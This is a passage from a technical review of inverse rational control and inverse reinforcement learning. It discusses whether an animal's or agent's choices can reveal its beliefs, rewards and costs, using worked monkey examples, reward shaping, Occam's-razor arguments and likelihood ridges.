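where *k̄* is its average precision and η sets how fast the cost *K* rises with precision. Random error also enters later, between seeing and choosing. Grujic and colleagues didn't fit the distribution of precision to the choices directly. They computed the best one for each scheme, given the costs and the noise.

With the amounts of noise estimated for these mice, the model's best strategy is to see the rarer angles closer to vertical more precisely, and the mice's choices fitted this pattern. The mice also devoted relatively more precision to near-vertical angles when those angles earned larger rewards, and less when horizontal angles did. The common view that the brain should see the most frequent stimuli most precisely holds in the model if precision takes few resources and the later error is small.

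The model fitted better than a purely descriptive model with the same number of parameters, and better than one that spread precision evenly. A version that let precision take any shape across the angles fitted no better, which is the most persuasive comparison because that version was much more flexible. With the average fitted parameters, using the distribution suited to the wrong scheme would reduce the reward by about 10% to 20%.

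Mice seem to adjust which angles they see well according to reward. But the Bayesian models that Grujic and colleagues compared all assumed that the mouse knew how often each angle appears. The comparisons support adjustable precision that takes resources over fixed precision, but they leave open whether a mouse with mistaken beliefs about how often each angle appears could have made the same choices.

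### Learning which thoughts are worth having

If thinking takes effort, so does working out the best way to think. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) suggest that a brain could avoid this problem by learning good habits of thought from experience. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, to choose between items. At each step the network could either choose an item or take a "mental action", which returned a noisy sample of one item's value and incurred a small penalty. Training maximized total reward minus these penalties. The researchers then froze the connections, so any further adjustment had to come from the network's internal activity.

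The networks learned to sample the items whose values they were least sure of. With three items, they soon stopped sampling the worst one, as people also seem to do, judging by their eye movements. Chen and colleagues could also decode an ideal Bayesian's running estimates almost perfectly from the networks' activity.

They then compared the networks with recordings from macaques choosing between two pictures that predicted different rewards. In the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, which represents the value of options, activity alternated between representing the value of the picture the monkey eventually chose and the value of the other. The networks' activity also alternated, and in both the monkeys and the networks, activity represented the chosen option for more of the time.

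| Change in the number of alternations | Macaques | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of value of the chosen option (regression coefficient) | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| Per unit of value of the other option (regression coefficient) | +0.32 | +0.18 |
| On error trials, compared with correct trials | more | more |

Each option's value had an effect in the same direction in the networks and the monkeys, but the chosen option's value mattered more in the networks, while the other option's value mattered more in the monkeys. The networks also had to sample for a minimum number of steps, to match a rule in the monkeys' task. In a second data set, the value of the picture that a monkey looked at first could be read from its brain activity before the value of the second, as in the networks. Any process that considers options in turn would be expected to show this order, whether or not it is penalized for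 each step. The comparison therefore supports step-by-step evaluation more directly than it supports a trade-off between reward and the amount of thinking.

### Inferring the limits from behavior

One can also invert a resource-rational model, as inverse rational control inverts a POMDP, to find the limits that best explain a record of choices. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both what an agent wants and how long it thinks. They object to the softmax because it makes the chance of an error depend only on how much reward the error loses, and ignores how hard the right answer is to find. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue when the route to the orange is hard to work out, which a softmax model cannot represent.

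In their model, the agent plans with an algorithm that can stop after any number of steps and give its best answer so far. The budget β is the number of steps, and the observer averages over its possible values:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta \mid \eta)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, \beta)$$

The observer estimates the rewards *R* and the parameters η, which describe how often the agent uses each budget. The algorithm passes through all the shorter budgets on its way to the longest, so considering every budget takes no longer than considering the longest one alone.

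Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these planning limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, against 20% for a softmax model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors entirely to the estimated rewards, so even under ideal conditions the method recovered the agents' planning limits better than their rewards.

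With people, the gains in prediction were small. In a game where one player describes a color so that another can pick it out, a model with budgets fitted to players' skill identified the intended color 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a model with no recursive reasoning. In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best competing model that adjusted to the players' strength.

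The inferred budgets are more interesting than these percentages because they follow patterns that were not built into the model. In chess, they rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength, and the time allowed for a move. In the color game, the weakest players seemed to describe each color literally, while stronger ones sometimes allowed for how the listener might misunderstand.

All of these estimates depend on what the researchers held fixed. They specified the planning algorithm and, in the maze, the formula by which the agent judges unfinished routes. The agents could see the full state and knew the rules. For chess, the researchers learned one way of evaluating positions from about 6 million moves and used it for every group of players when estimating their budgets. A player who searches deeply but judges positions badly could therefore look like one who hardly searches.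 Grujic and colleagues likewise fixed the rewards and the mouse's knowledge of the angles, and estimated the cost of precision and the noise.

### Can a cost function explain anything?

If the analyst can assign any penalty to using limited resources, it seems that any behavior could count as the best use of them. For example, a monkey that never presses might find deciding whether to press exhausting. The same worry arose about mistaken beliefs, and here too the answer depends on what the analyst commits to beforehand.

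Lieder and Griffiths want the limits to come from what psychologists and neuroscientists have measured about the mind, and they treat those limits as fixed when they derive the best strategy. Combining the limits with the assumption of rationality leaves fewer possible mechanisms than using either alone. Grujic and colleagues similarly defend their cost on visual precision by arguing that precision depends on how active neurons are, and that the brain's energy use rises almost in proportion to that activity.

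A stricter approach is to fit the limits once and keep them fixed across experiments. In *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, Jakob and Gershman (2023) model short-term memory as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information on average. They fitted the model's parameters to one experiment and then applied it to others without refitting. Among other things, the model reproduced an odd effect of timing. People remember a color less well after a longer delay, but a longer rest between trials makes up for it, so performance is similar when both intervals are short and when both are long. In the model, this happens because the limit applies to an average that includes the rest periods. An arbitrary penalty, adjusted separately to each experiment, would not have predicted this.

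Jakob and Gershman assume a fixed capacity, whereas the two-box animal gives up some reward for each bit it processes. An animal that can process at most 0.005 bits opens the correct box 54% of the time whether the food is worth 1 or 2. If the animal instead gives up 4 units of reward per bit, its accuracy rises from 54% to 59% when the food is worth 2 instead of 1.

Even a completely free cost of information doesn't permit everything. Suppose that an animal is right with probability *q*₁ when food is worth *V*₁ and with probability *q*₂ when it is worth *V*₂, and let *K*(*q*) be any cost of being that accurate. If each accuracy was the best available for its stakes, then

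$$V_1 q_1 - K(q_1) \ge V_1 q_2 - K(q_2), \qquad V_2 q_2 - K(q_2) \ge V_2 q_1 - K(q_1)$$

Adding the two inequalities eliminates *K*:

$$(V_1 - V_2)(q_1 - q_2) \ge 0$$

An animal that becomes less accurate when the food gets better violates this condition, and no cost function can explain its behavior. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean derived tests of this kind for any number of choices and outcomes. Their tests check whether a subject could have earned more in total by swapping the information it gathered for one decision with that gathered for another.

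The tests don't assume a particular *K*, but they do assume that the experimenter knows what each outcome is worth to the subject, that the subject knows the true odds, and that the cost of information is the same at both stakes. For example, a monkey that grows full during a session may value a larger portion less than the experimenter thinks, and so fail the test even though it makes the best use of its limited attention.

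## The case that behavior cannot reveal both beliefs and rewards

When the experimenter has to infer what an outcome is worth to the animal along with the animal's beliefs, even a single decision is ambiguous. Suppose a monkey has one chance to press. It believes that the box holds food with probability *b*, values the food at *r* and loses *c* by pressing. It then presses with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{b\,r - c}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

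The logistic function σ is the softmax for two options.

Suppose two monkeys each have a press cost of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.2. A hopeful monkey thinks food is 50% likely and values it at 1. A greedy monkey thinks food is only 25% likely but values it at 2. Each expects 0.5 from the box before subtracting the cost, so each presses 73% of the time. If the experimenter doubles the portion and both monkeys value it twice as much, each expects 1.0 and presses 97% of the time. If the portion and its value to both monkeys are halved instead, both press 44% of the time. Portion size changes *r*, but the choice depends only on the product of *b* and *r*, so changing the portion cannot distinguish the monkeys.

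Fixing the value of food at 1, as Wu and colleagues do, doesn't remove the ambiguity. On that scale the greedy monkey has a press cost of 0.15 and a temperature of 0.1. Its belief is still 25%, and it still presses exactly as often as the hopeful monkey.

Varying the light doesn't help either if the experimenter leaves open what the monkey assumes about the food. Suppose the greedy monkey thinks half of the food in the boxes is spoiled, but otherwise shares the hopeful monkey's model. After any sequence of colors, it thinks a meal is half as likely as the hopeful monkey does, but values the meal twice as much. A press empties the box whether or not the food is spoiled, so the two monkeys would make the same choices throughout the two-box task. The greedy monkey should eventually notice that it never finds spoiled food, but until it revises its assumptions, its behavior will match the hopeful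 monkey's.

### When an outcome's worth depends on the state

Decision theorists met this problem while trying to define subjective probability. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as though maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. That distribution is unique only if a given prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Without this assumption, one can pick any positive weight *w*(*s*) for each state and define

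$$p'(s) = \frac{w(s)\,p(s)}{W}, \qquad u'(s,x) = \frac{W}{w(s)}\,u(s,x), \qquad W = \sum_s w(s)\,p(s)$$

The product of probability and utility in each state is unchanged, so every prospect has the same expected utility as before and every choice stays the same.

Robert Aumann described an example of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and someone offers him a bet on whether she will survive. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. He would then value a bet on her survival as highly as a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability 2/3. An observer who assumed that money is worth the same to him whether or not she survives would conclude that he is 67% sure she will live.

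His choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because he prefers more money to less whether or not she survives. Edi Karni and others have argued from such cases that the unique probability usually inferred from choices depends on a convention about utility, which choices among ordinary bets cannot test. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind suggested in 1983 that the observer could also use hypothetical choices, in which people imagine that each state has some stated probability, but a monkey can't be asked to do this.

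### A prior for almost any cost

Even when outcomes have the same worth in every state, the observer may not know how the animal weighs one kind of error against another. The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, shows how much this leaves undetermined. A decision rule tells an agent what to do after each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. If there are finitely many states and the agent may choose at random between rules, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior over the states.

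With two states, a drawing proves this. Each rule is a point, with its average loss when the box is full on one axis and when the box is empty on the other. Randomizing between two rules gives the points on the segment between them, so the rules fill a convex region. Nothing in the region lies below and to the left of an admissible rule, so some straight line through that rule's point leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities, and the rule has the lowest average loss under that prior.

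The theorem takes the losses as given, and changing them changes the prior. Suppose a monkey with one chance to press does so only if the light shows a 3 or a 4, and that it knows how the colors relate to the food. A 3 multiplies the odds of food by 2.25, and a 2 leaves them unchanged. If food is worth 1, pressing pays when the odds exceed *c*/(1 − *c*). The rule is therefore optimal for a whole range of priors at each cost:

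| Cost of pressing | Prior probabilities of food that make the rule optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% to 30% |
| 0.5 | 31% to 50% |
| 0.8 | 64% to 80% |

A pessimist who hardly minds pressing and an optimist who hates it would follow the same rule.

Some behavior still cannot be justified in this way. A monkey that presses only when the light shows a 0 or a 1 will find less food and waste more presses than one that presses only at a 3 or a 4, so no prior makes its rule optimal. This assumes that the monkey understands the light. A method that looks for mistaken internal models might allow that the monkey may think blue means food, and then even this rule becomes rational.

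### Rewards in a sequence of choices

Economists have studied the same question for people who make a series of choices, such as when to replace a machine. John Rust proved in 1994 that without further assumptions such choices do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs about the future and discount factor. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 which extra assumptions would be enough. Rawat and Rust explain the core of the problem. If an agent follows a softmax policy, an observer who knows how often it takes each action in a state can calculate only differences in value:

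$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Even if an experimenter could see which state the monkey was in, the earlier version of the two-box task with 600 states would give only 2,400 independent choice probabilities. There are four per state because the probabilities of the five actions must sum to one. But there would be 3,000 rewards to infer if each state and action could have its own. So even an experimenter who also knew how the monkey expected the world to change would have 600 more unknown rewards than independent probabilities, one for each state.

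Rawat and Rust give an extreme illustration. Set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, multiplied by the temperature:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Setting the reward for each action to τ log π, where τ is the temperature and π is the probability that the animal chooses that action, fits any behavior perfectly. In the economists' model, the value of being in state *s* is τ log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/τ), summed over the actions. If *Q* = τ log π, the sum is the total of the choice probabilities, which is 1, so every state has a value of zero and *Q* equals the immediate reward. For a monkey that presses 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, the formula gives a reward of −0.06 for pressing and −0.26 for waiting. The monkey is rewarded for the actions themselves and has no reason to plan ahead, so these rewards fit its behavior whatever it believes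 about how food comes and goes.

This formula is one member of a large family. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state and define

$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

An agent with rewards *R*ₕ behaves exactly like one with rewards *R*. The added terms cancel along any path, because the γ*h* that the agent expects on entering a state offsets the *h* it loses one step later. Only −*h* of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that. Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount of value, so the agent's choice stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call the added part a shaping term, after work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999. The same result holds when the state is hidden, with *h* averaged over the agent's belief.

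To see how different two such agents can be, give the first box a transparent lid, so that the monkey always knows whether it is full. A hungry monkey has the usual rewards. With *h* = 1 for a full box, *h* = 0 for an empty one and a discount factor of 0.9, shaping turns it into this rival:

| Box | Action | Reward, hungry monkey | Reward, tidy monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Press | 0.70 | −0.165 |
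| Full | Wait | 0 | −0.145 |
| Empty | Press | −0.30 | −0.165 |
| Empty | Wait | 0 | 0.135 |

The tidy monkey gets no reward from eating, since a press gives it the same reward whether or not the box contains food. It likes to sit by an empty box, so it presses a full one to empty it. If both monkeys plan perfectly, each prefers pressing a full box to leaving it by 0.20, and leaving an empty box alone to pressing it by 0.30.

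The match depends on how food comes and goes. If food instead appears or vanishes with probability one half at every step, pressing no longer affects whether the box will be full. At a temperature of 0.2, the hungry monkey then presses a full box 97% of the time, while the tidy monkey, which no longer has a reason to press, does so only 48% of the time. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards equivalent in one environment can lead to different behavior in another. Experiments can use such differences to help tell the rewards apart.

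The assumption usually credited to Magnac and Thesmar is that the observer knows the reward of one anchor action in every state. If the observer knows that waiting is worth exactly zero whether the box is full or empty, that rules out the tidy monkey and every other rival with shaped rewards, because a nonzero *h* would have to equal its own discounted average after waiting, which is impossible when γ is below 1. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the choices perfectly.

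An anchor is enough only if the observer knows what the agent believes about the dynamics. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Inverse rational control drops that assumption. With the lid still transparent and waiting still worth zero, suppose a monkey values food at 0.73 and believes that food vanishes with probability 0.25 per step (the true probability is 0.05). It prefers pressing a full box to leaving it by 0.20, the same margin as the hungry monkey, which has the correct belief and values food at 1. The first monkey is in a hurry because it thinks the food won't last, and the hungry monkey because it wants the food more.

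The source of randomness in the choices is also ambiguous. Economists attribute it to whims that the observer can't see, while many machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets an extra reward for varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scales the two models have the same action values and the same softmax policy, so we can't use a record of states and actions to distinguish a monkey with passing whims from one that enjoys variety.

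### Separating what an agent wants from how it chooses

All these results assume that the agent is rational in some sense. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and ask how a machine could learn people's preferences from their behavior. They represent a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases, limitations and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

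Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner that turns rewards into a policy could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. An observer who acts on a guess about the rewards therefore risks a large mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any course of action, some reward function would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

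When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. They point to three simple but absurd combinations. Suppose the observed policy is to press only when the light shows a 3 or a 4.

- The monkey wants nothing and follows the rule mechanically.
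- The monkey wants only to follow the rule, and always does what it most wants at that moment.
- The monkey wants only to break the rule, and always does what it least wants.

These absurd combinations must be among the simplest explanations because each can be built from the shortest program for any compatible planner and reward function. Running that planner on that reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd combinations. Each one is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. A similar argument applies to the explanation that a sensible person would give. If that explanation is that the monkey likes food and is fairly good at getting it, reversing both parts gives a monkey that hates food and is fairly bad at avoiding it. The reversal adds very little code, and the predicted behavior is identical.

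### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in their argument. They prove that the absurd explanations are simple but only conjecture that the sensible one is much more complex. Their reasons are that the sensible explanation would have to specify the exact strength of every bias, that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that nobody has found a simple method after thousands of years of trying.

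This does not settle the matter, because the sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest available. It is the simplest if no shorter program produces the same behavior. If a monkey's brain works out its presses from something like beliefs and desires, the shortest program for its behavior may contain those beliefs and desires. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because one would have to build them out of the sensible one.

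Simplicity might then favor the sensible explanation. The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of code, so if reversing the planner and the reward function takes ten bits, the original is about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed version. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In some unusual languages, the reversed version is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann haven't shown that simplicity leads to the wrong answer, but a difference of a few bits is weak grounds for concluding that a monkey likes food.

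A different reply is that the argument would also undermine physics. One could explain the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but few people think this seriously threatens physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the original paper, accepts that no data could change the relative probability of two physical theories with identical predictions, but points out that this doesn't matter, because either theory will do for making predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that preferences are different, because people attribute them to one another both to predict behavior and to satisfy those preferences. A zookeeper who thinks that a monkey hates food will treat it differently from one who thinks that it likes food, even if both predict every press correctly.

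People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. A few such assumptions are easy to add. A sentence or two would rule out the three absurd versions of the monkey, but slightly less absurd versions would remain.

Evolution is one possible source of such assumptions, and resource-rational analysis often uses it. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this approach for people because human goals are not the same as evolution's. Their objection is weaker for a hungry monkey and a box of food. Natural selection alone can't exclude the reversed monkey, since an ancestor that hated food and failed to avoid it would have left as many descendants as one that liked food. But it does give good reason to expect food, effort and danger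 to matter to the animal, and an experimenter needs far fewer assumptions to study foraging than to work out everything a person values.

### How much of a world model behavior determines

When behavior doesn't determine beliefs and rewards uniquely, it may still narrow them down. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate by how much in one setting. They write about AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any agent that has a model of cause and effect and takes the action it expects to work best.

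In this setup, the observer wants to predict what an agent will do when something changes, and has two large advantages. The observer can measure the agent's utility, and the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. Doctors now plan to give everyone a second drug that sets blood pressure to a level that two-fifths of the patients already had. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything seen so far but disagree about the new situation:

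| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, the other model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with one model would choose B, and an agent with the other would choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the agent has.

Yet the past data limit the possibilities. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had the new blood pressure. Among them, A works for half and B for all. The other 60% could respond in any way. Treatment A must therefore work for between 20% and 80% of all patients, and treatment B for between 40% and 100%. B's advantage is then between −40 and +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without any data.

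The range widens under weaker assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the familiar environment are only roughly right, by a particular measure of error, the range is −55 to +88. If the observer sees only a proxy for the agent's utility, and the agent considers a good result on the proxy good at least 90% of the time, the range is −64 to +82. The data exclude nothing if the proxy could be unrelated to what the agent wants, or if the agent learns that the environment has changed but not how.

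Inverse rational control has neither of these advantages. Even in the more favorable case that Bellot and colleagues describe, behavior determines only part of the agent's world model.

### What the results assume

Each of these results leaves part of the model unrestricted. Savage's problem arises because a prize's value may differ between states by any factor. Shaping and the logarithmic formula need a separate reward for every state and action, and Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. Wu and colleagues replace the 3,000 possible rewards in the two-box task with three numbers, none of which can represent a reward for sitting by an empty box. Their restrictions therefore rule out many explanations that the data cannot rule out, but whether they rule out enough to identify the monkey's beliefs and rewards depends on the family of models.

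The POMDP already imposes part of the restriction by making the expected reward for an action an average weighted by the animal's belief. When the animal has to plan ahead, the logarithm of its choice probabilities is generally not such an average. Applying the logarithmic formula to that animal would require rewards that depend on everything it has seen and done, which few biologists would find plausible.

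Observing the animal in more than one environment resolves some of these ambiguities but not others. The hungry monkey and the tidy one behave identically only while food comes and goes at the same rates, so an experimenter can tell them apart by changing those rates. But not every change helps, since doubling the portion doesn't separate the hopeful monkey from the greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains in any number of environments, because a monkey that wants nothing can follow a different mechanical rule in each.

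Finally, the results assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every situation. No experiment provides this, so the problem is harder than the results suggest. The first two monkeys in this account could be told apart in theory, but their pressing rates were almost identical. In a short experiment, explanations that differ so little are as hard to tell apart as ones that predict exactly the same behavior.

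## How far modeling assumptions settle the question

Inverse rational control leaves much less undetermined than the impossibility results do. In the first version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow call the joint estimation of rewards and dynamics ill-posed in general, meaning that the data do not fix a single answer. They add that a sufficiently constrained model makes the problem solvable. The dispute is over whether the solution is what the animal believes and wants, or only the one answer among many that the constraints allow.

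### What each assumption rules out

If we assume the monkey can be wrong only about the numbers in the task, we exclude the greedy monkey, whose beliefs are always half as strong as the hopeful monkey's. Under Bayes' rule, each step toward red must multiply the odds of food by the same factor, which is 2.25 for a correct model of the light. If the hopeful monkey has a correct model and has just emptied the box, its beliefs one time step later range from 3% at the bluest color to 47% at the reddest. The greedy monkey's beliefs are half of these, so its odds rise by a factor of 2.20 at the first step toward red but only 1.86 at the last. No choice of rates and color parameters makes the factor vary like this.

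The data did not exclude the greedy monkey, though, because it makes the same choices as the hopeful one. If the real animal is greedy, the method still infers the hopeful monkey and fits the behavior perfectly. The tidy monkey is also excluded by an assumption, that only three numbers describe the rewards and costs.

Setting the value of food at 1 does not restrict the model, but it complicates comparisons. If a monkey gets full during a session and food becomes worth half as much to it, its press cost on this scale doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and its temperature from 0.2 to 0.4. An experimenter might mistake these increases for fatigue.

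The discount factor is usually fixed too. Kwon and colleagues train their networks with 0.99, so every simulated animal shares that value, but a real animal may not. Suppose the monkey from the background section has two steps left, a belief of 0.4 and a press cost of 0.3, but gives the next step only half the weight of the present one. It presses 51% of the time. An experimenter who knows its beliefs and its temperature of 0.2, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, would infer a press cost of about 0.13 instead of the true 0.3.

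The softmax lets the experimenter infer the difference in value between pressing and waiting from the pressing rate at every color, provided the curve has the right shape. A monkey that always took the best action would reveal only the belief at which it switches from waiting to pressing, and many pairs of prior and cost give the same threshold.

### Anchors in the task

At some moments in a task, the experimenter knows the animal's belief without inferring it. In the two-box task this happens right after a press, when Wu and colleagues reset the belief to zero whatever rates the monkey assumes.

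Suppose the monkey can choose again before new food could appear. The box is empty whether it presses or waits, so both actions lead to the same future, and only the cost of pressing separates them:

$$Q(0,\text{press}) - Q(0,\text{wait}) = -c, \qquad \frac{\pi(\text{press})}{\pi(\text{wait})} = e^{-c/\tau}$$

The assumed rates, the color parameters and the discount factor all cancel. With a cost of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.2, the monkey presses an empty box 18% of the time. The experimenter can use that percentage to calculate the ratio of cost to temperature, which is 1.5.

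The anchor determines only that ratio. The two monkeys in the first table, with costs of 0.30 and 0.38, had ratios of 1.50 and 1.41, so the first would press 18% of the time and the second 20%. An experimenter would need about 4,600 choices before the record was typically 20 times more probable if the right monkey had produced it than if the other had. Wu and colleagues' whole simulation lasted 5,000 steps.

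The anchor also depends on the softmax. If the monkey chooses at random a tenth of the time, it presses in 21% of its choices, and the experimenter infers a ratio of 1.30. If a step passes before the monkey can choose again, its belief has risen to the appearance rate it assumes, so the experimenter can no longer isolate the cost.

### Ridges in the likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability of the recorded behavior under those parameters. Plotted against two unknown parameters, it forms a surface whose highest point is the best fit. When a change in one parameter can make up for a change in the other, the peak becomes a long, narrow ridge, and very different values along it fit almost equally well.

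Suppose a monkey has emptied the box, one step has passed, and the monkey has one chance to press. It assumes that food appears with probability 0.15, and its press cost is 0.30. The experimenter knows that the monkey's temperature is 0.2 and that it understands the light, but has to estimate the food probability it assumes and its press cost.

| Color of the light | Rate 0.15, cost 0.30 (true) | Rate 0.20, cost 0.30 | Rate 0.20, cost 0.35 | Rate 0.20, cost 0.25 |
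|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bluest) | 21% | 22% | 18% | 27% |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 22% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% | 32% | 44% |
| 3 | 48% | 57% | 51% | 63% |
| 4 (reddest) | 70% | 78% | 74% | 82% |
| Choices needed to favor the true values 20 to 1 | | 420 | 2,500 | 110 |

Raising the rate and the cost together nearly cancels out, because the monkey is more hopeful but also more reluctant.

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the landscape curves at the summit. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) defines it as the negative expected second derivative of the log-likelihood. For *N* choices by this monkey, it is

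$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{N}{\tau^2}\sum_k P(k)\,p_k(1-p_k)\begin{pmatrix} g_k^2 & -g_k \\ -g_k & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where *P*(*k*) is the probability of color *k*, *p*ₖ the probability of pressing when the light shows it, and *g*ₖ how fast the belief at that color rises with the assumed rate. The first row and column stand for the rate and the second for the cost.

The matrix for any single color has a determinant of zero, so an experimenter who saw choices at only one color could not separate the rate from the cost. The two can be separated only because *g*ₖ differs between colors, rising from 0.26 at the bluest to 1.95 at the reddest, but the reddest color appears only 4% of the time here.

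The inverse of the matrix gives the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have (*From Controllability to Information*, 2025). After 1,000 choices, the standard errors are at best 0.029 for the rate and 0.031 for the cost, and the errors have a correlation of 0.90. If the experimenter knew the cost beforehand, the standard error for the rate could shrink to 0.013.

Separate error bars do not show this correlation. When the estimated rate is 0.15 and the estimated cost is 0.30, their 95% intervals include both alternatives in the last two columns of the table. But after 1,000 choices, the record would typically be only about three times less probable with a rate of 0.20 and a cost of 0.35 than with the true values, and more than 100 billion times less probable with a rate of 0.20 and a cost of 0.25. Reporting the correlation lets readers see which combinations the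 data exclude.

Daptardar and his coauthors gave a separate 95% interval for each parameter in their firefly simulations. Their printed formula takes the square root of the inverse matrix and then the diagonal, but the diagonal should come first. Intervals computed that way are too short when errors are correlated. The interval for the rate in the monkey example would be 16% too short.

Some ridges are perfectly level, so collecting more data of the same kind never shortens them. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026), a study of automatic control, calls a direction "invisible" if the parameters can change along it without altering the data collected under a given controller. The hopeful and greedy monkeys lie on a level ridge if the experimenter allows for the possibility of spoiled food.

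A different kind of observation can help distinguish between parameter values along a ridge. If the monkeys with costs of 0.30 and 0.35 could press again immediately after emptying the box, they would do so 18% and 15% of the time, respectively. About 680 of these choices would be enough to favor the true values 20 to 1, compared with 2,500 choices made one step later.

Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the 2018 version of their two-box study. Their third figure compares the agent's parameters with the estimates, and the caption says that "the agent expects higher appearing rates and lower disappearing rates", with a higher pressing cost compensating. "The agent" here must mean the one reconstructed from the estimates. The simulated agent assumed that food disappears twice as often as it really does, so the caption would be wrong about disappearing rates if it compared that agent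 with the world.

The fit overestimated the animal's optimism, then raised its press cost to bring the predicted number of presses back down. A reader who took the caption to describe the animal would attribute to the animal an optimism that came from the estimation error.

The same trade-off appeared in the simpler version of the task, where the estimated press cost was 0.44 instead of 0.30. Five steps after a meal at the first box, the agent assigns food a probability of 47% with the estimated parameters and 40% with the original ones.

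### What parameter recovery can show

A recovery test exposes such ridges, as well as programming mistakes and samples that are too small. Kwon and colleagues fitted 20 simulated agents with different parameters to measure how the error shrinks with more data. They expect errors in other tasks to fall at the same rate, but from a different starting level that depends on how much the actions vary.

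The simulated agents all come from the family of models being fitted, so the test can't show that a real animal belongs to that family. Daptardar and his coauthors add that a good fit to real data can't show this either, and that their choice of formulas for the dynamics and rewards introduces a bias. Adding parameters could reduce this bias but would make the model harder to compute and interpret. It can also create new ridges.

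A harsher test would simulate animals that violate one of the model's assumptions and fit the model to their behavior anyway. The monkey with the short horizon is one example. The error in its estimated press cost was far larger than the sampling error would be in a long record. Several such tests would show which estimates depend heavily on which assumptions.

One reviewer also asked for a comparison with the earlier Bayesian model of the firefly task. Kwon and colleagues replied that their method essentially contains that model and would give identical findings when restricted to it. That is a fair answer about fitting the same data, but it doesn't show how well the method predicts new data, since a larger model family can fit old behavior better and still predict new behavior worse.

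### When the model family is wrong

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied how badly a wrong assumption about an agent's decision process can distort its inferred rewards, first in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and then in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The second paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to stay below a chosen limit. They cover agents that choose perfectly, follow a softmax, or trade reward against varied behavior, and conclude that even mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

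The shaping terms from the previous section help explain why. Suppose an animal discounts by γ but the observer assumes γ′. Two animals with rewards *R* and *R*ₕ behave identically, so the observer must infer the same thing about both. But under the observer's assumption, their rewards differ by

$$R_h - R = \big[\gamma' E[h(s')] - h(s)\big] + (\gamma - \gamma')\,E[h(s')]$$

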